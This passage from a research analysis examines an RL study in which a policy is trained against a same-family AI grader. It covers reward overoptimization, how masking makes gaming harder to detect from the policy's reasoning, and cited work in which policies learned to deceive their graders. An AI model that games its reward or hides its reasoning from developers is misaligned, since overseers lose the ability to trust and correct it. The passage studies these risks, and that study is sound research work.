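Masking may also make gaming harder to detect. The overlap in wording between the policy's reasoning and its answers fell by 35% in the main run but rose by 4% without masking. A developer who reads the reasoning to learn why the policy gave an answer may therefore learn less from a masked policy. Shared wording is only a rough guide, though, because an answer can follow from the reasoning without repeating its words.

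### Overoptimization, a new style or both?

The change of style is well established, since it appeared under all five frameworks and in all three runs, and mostly followed the reward. Overoptimization would also mean that the grader's score kept rising while the arguments stopped improving, and the study doesn't establish either.

The tournament is one obstacle because each answer's score depends on the other answers in its group. The eight advantages always add up to zero, so their average stays the same whether the arguments are getting better or worse, and there is no rising training score to compare with a second curve. To measure any change, a developer would have to enter arguments from early and late in training in the same tournament, with a fixed grader.

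The other obstacle is that no one measured the quality of the trained policy's arguments. The benchmarks tested its verdicts, its advice and its reading of fables. They also compared only the starting model with the final checkpoint, so they couldn't show whether performance rose and then fell during training.

The most suspicious change is the loss of concessions. Words such as "although" and "even if" became rarer, while the reward followed the grader's verdicts on dialectic, which includes rebutting counterarguments. If the policy had stopped dealing with objections and still won on dialectic, the grader would be making a serious mistake. But a writer can answer an objection without those words. The prompts also asked for a clear recommendation from a single framework, so some of the new directness may be an improvement. On present evidence, the reward clearly changed the policy's style,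 and the policy may have overoptimized the reward.

The researchers left out several checks that could have narrowed this down. No person rated the trained policy's arguments. The only other grader, the larger Gemma model, belongs to the same family as the small one and may share its bias toward firm language. The researchers used it to rescore advice to Reddit users, not the arguments about dilemmas. They also never trained against a fixed grader, so they can't tell whether the style comes from a model judging itself or from comparing arguments in general.

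Another weakness is that DeepMind ran each configuration only once, so the confidence intervals cover variation between dilemmas and test items but not between training runs. Zhou's repeated runs showed that gaming can appear with one random seed and not with another. The DeepMind runs were also short, stopping after 48 steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, some policies took 700 steps or more to learn to deceive their graders.
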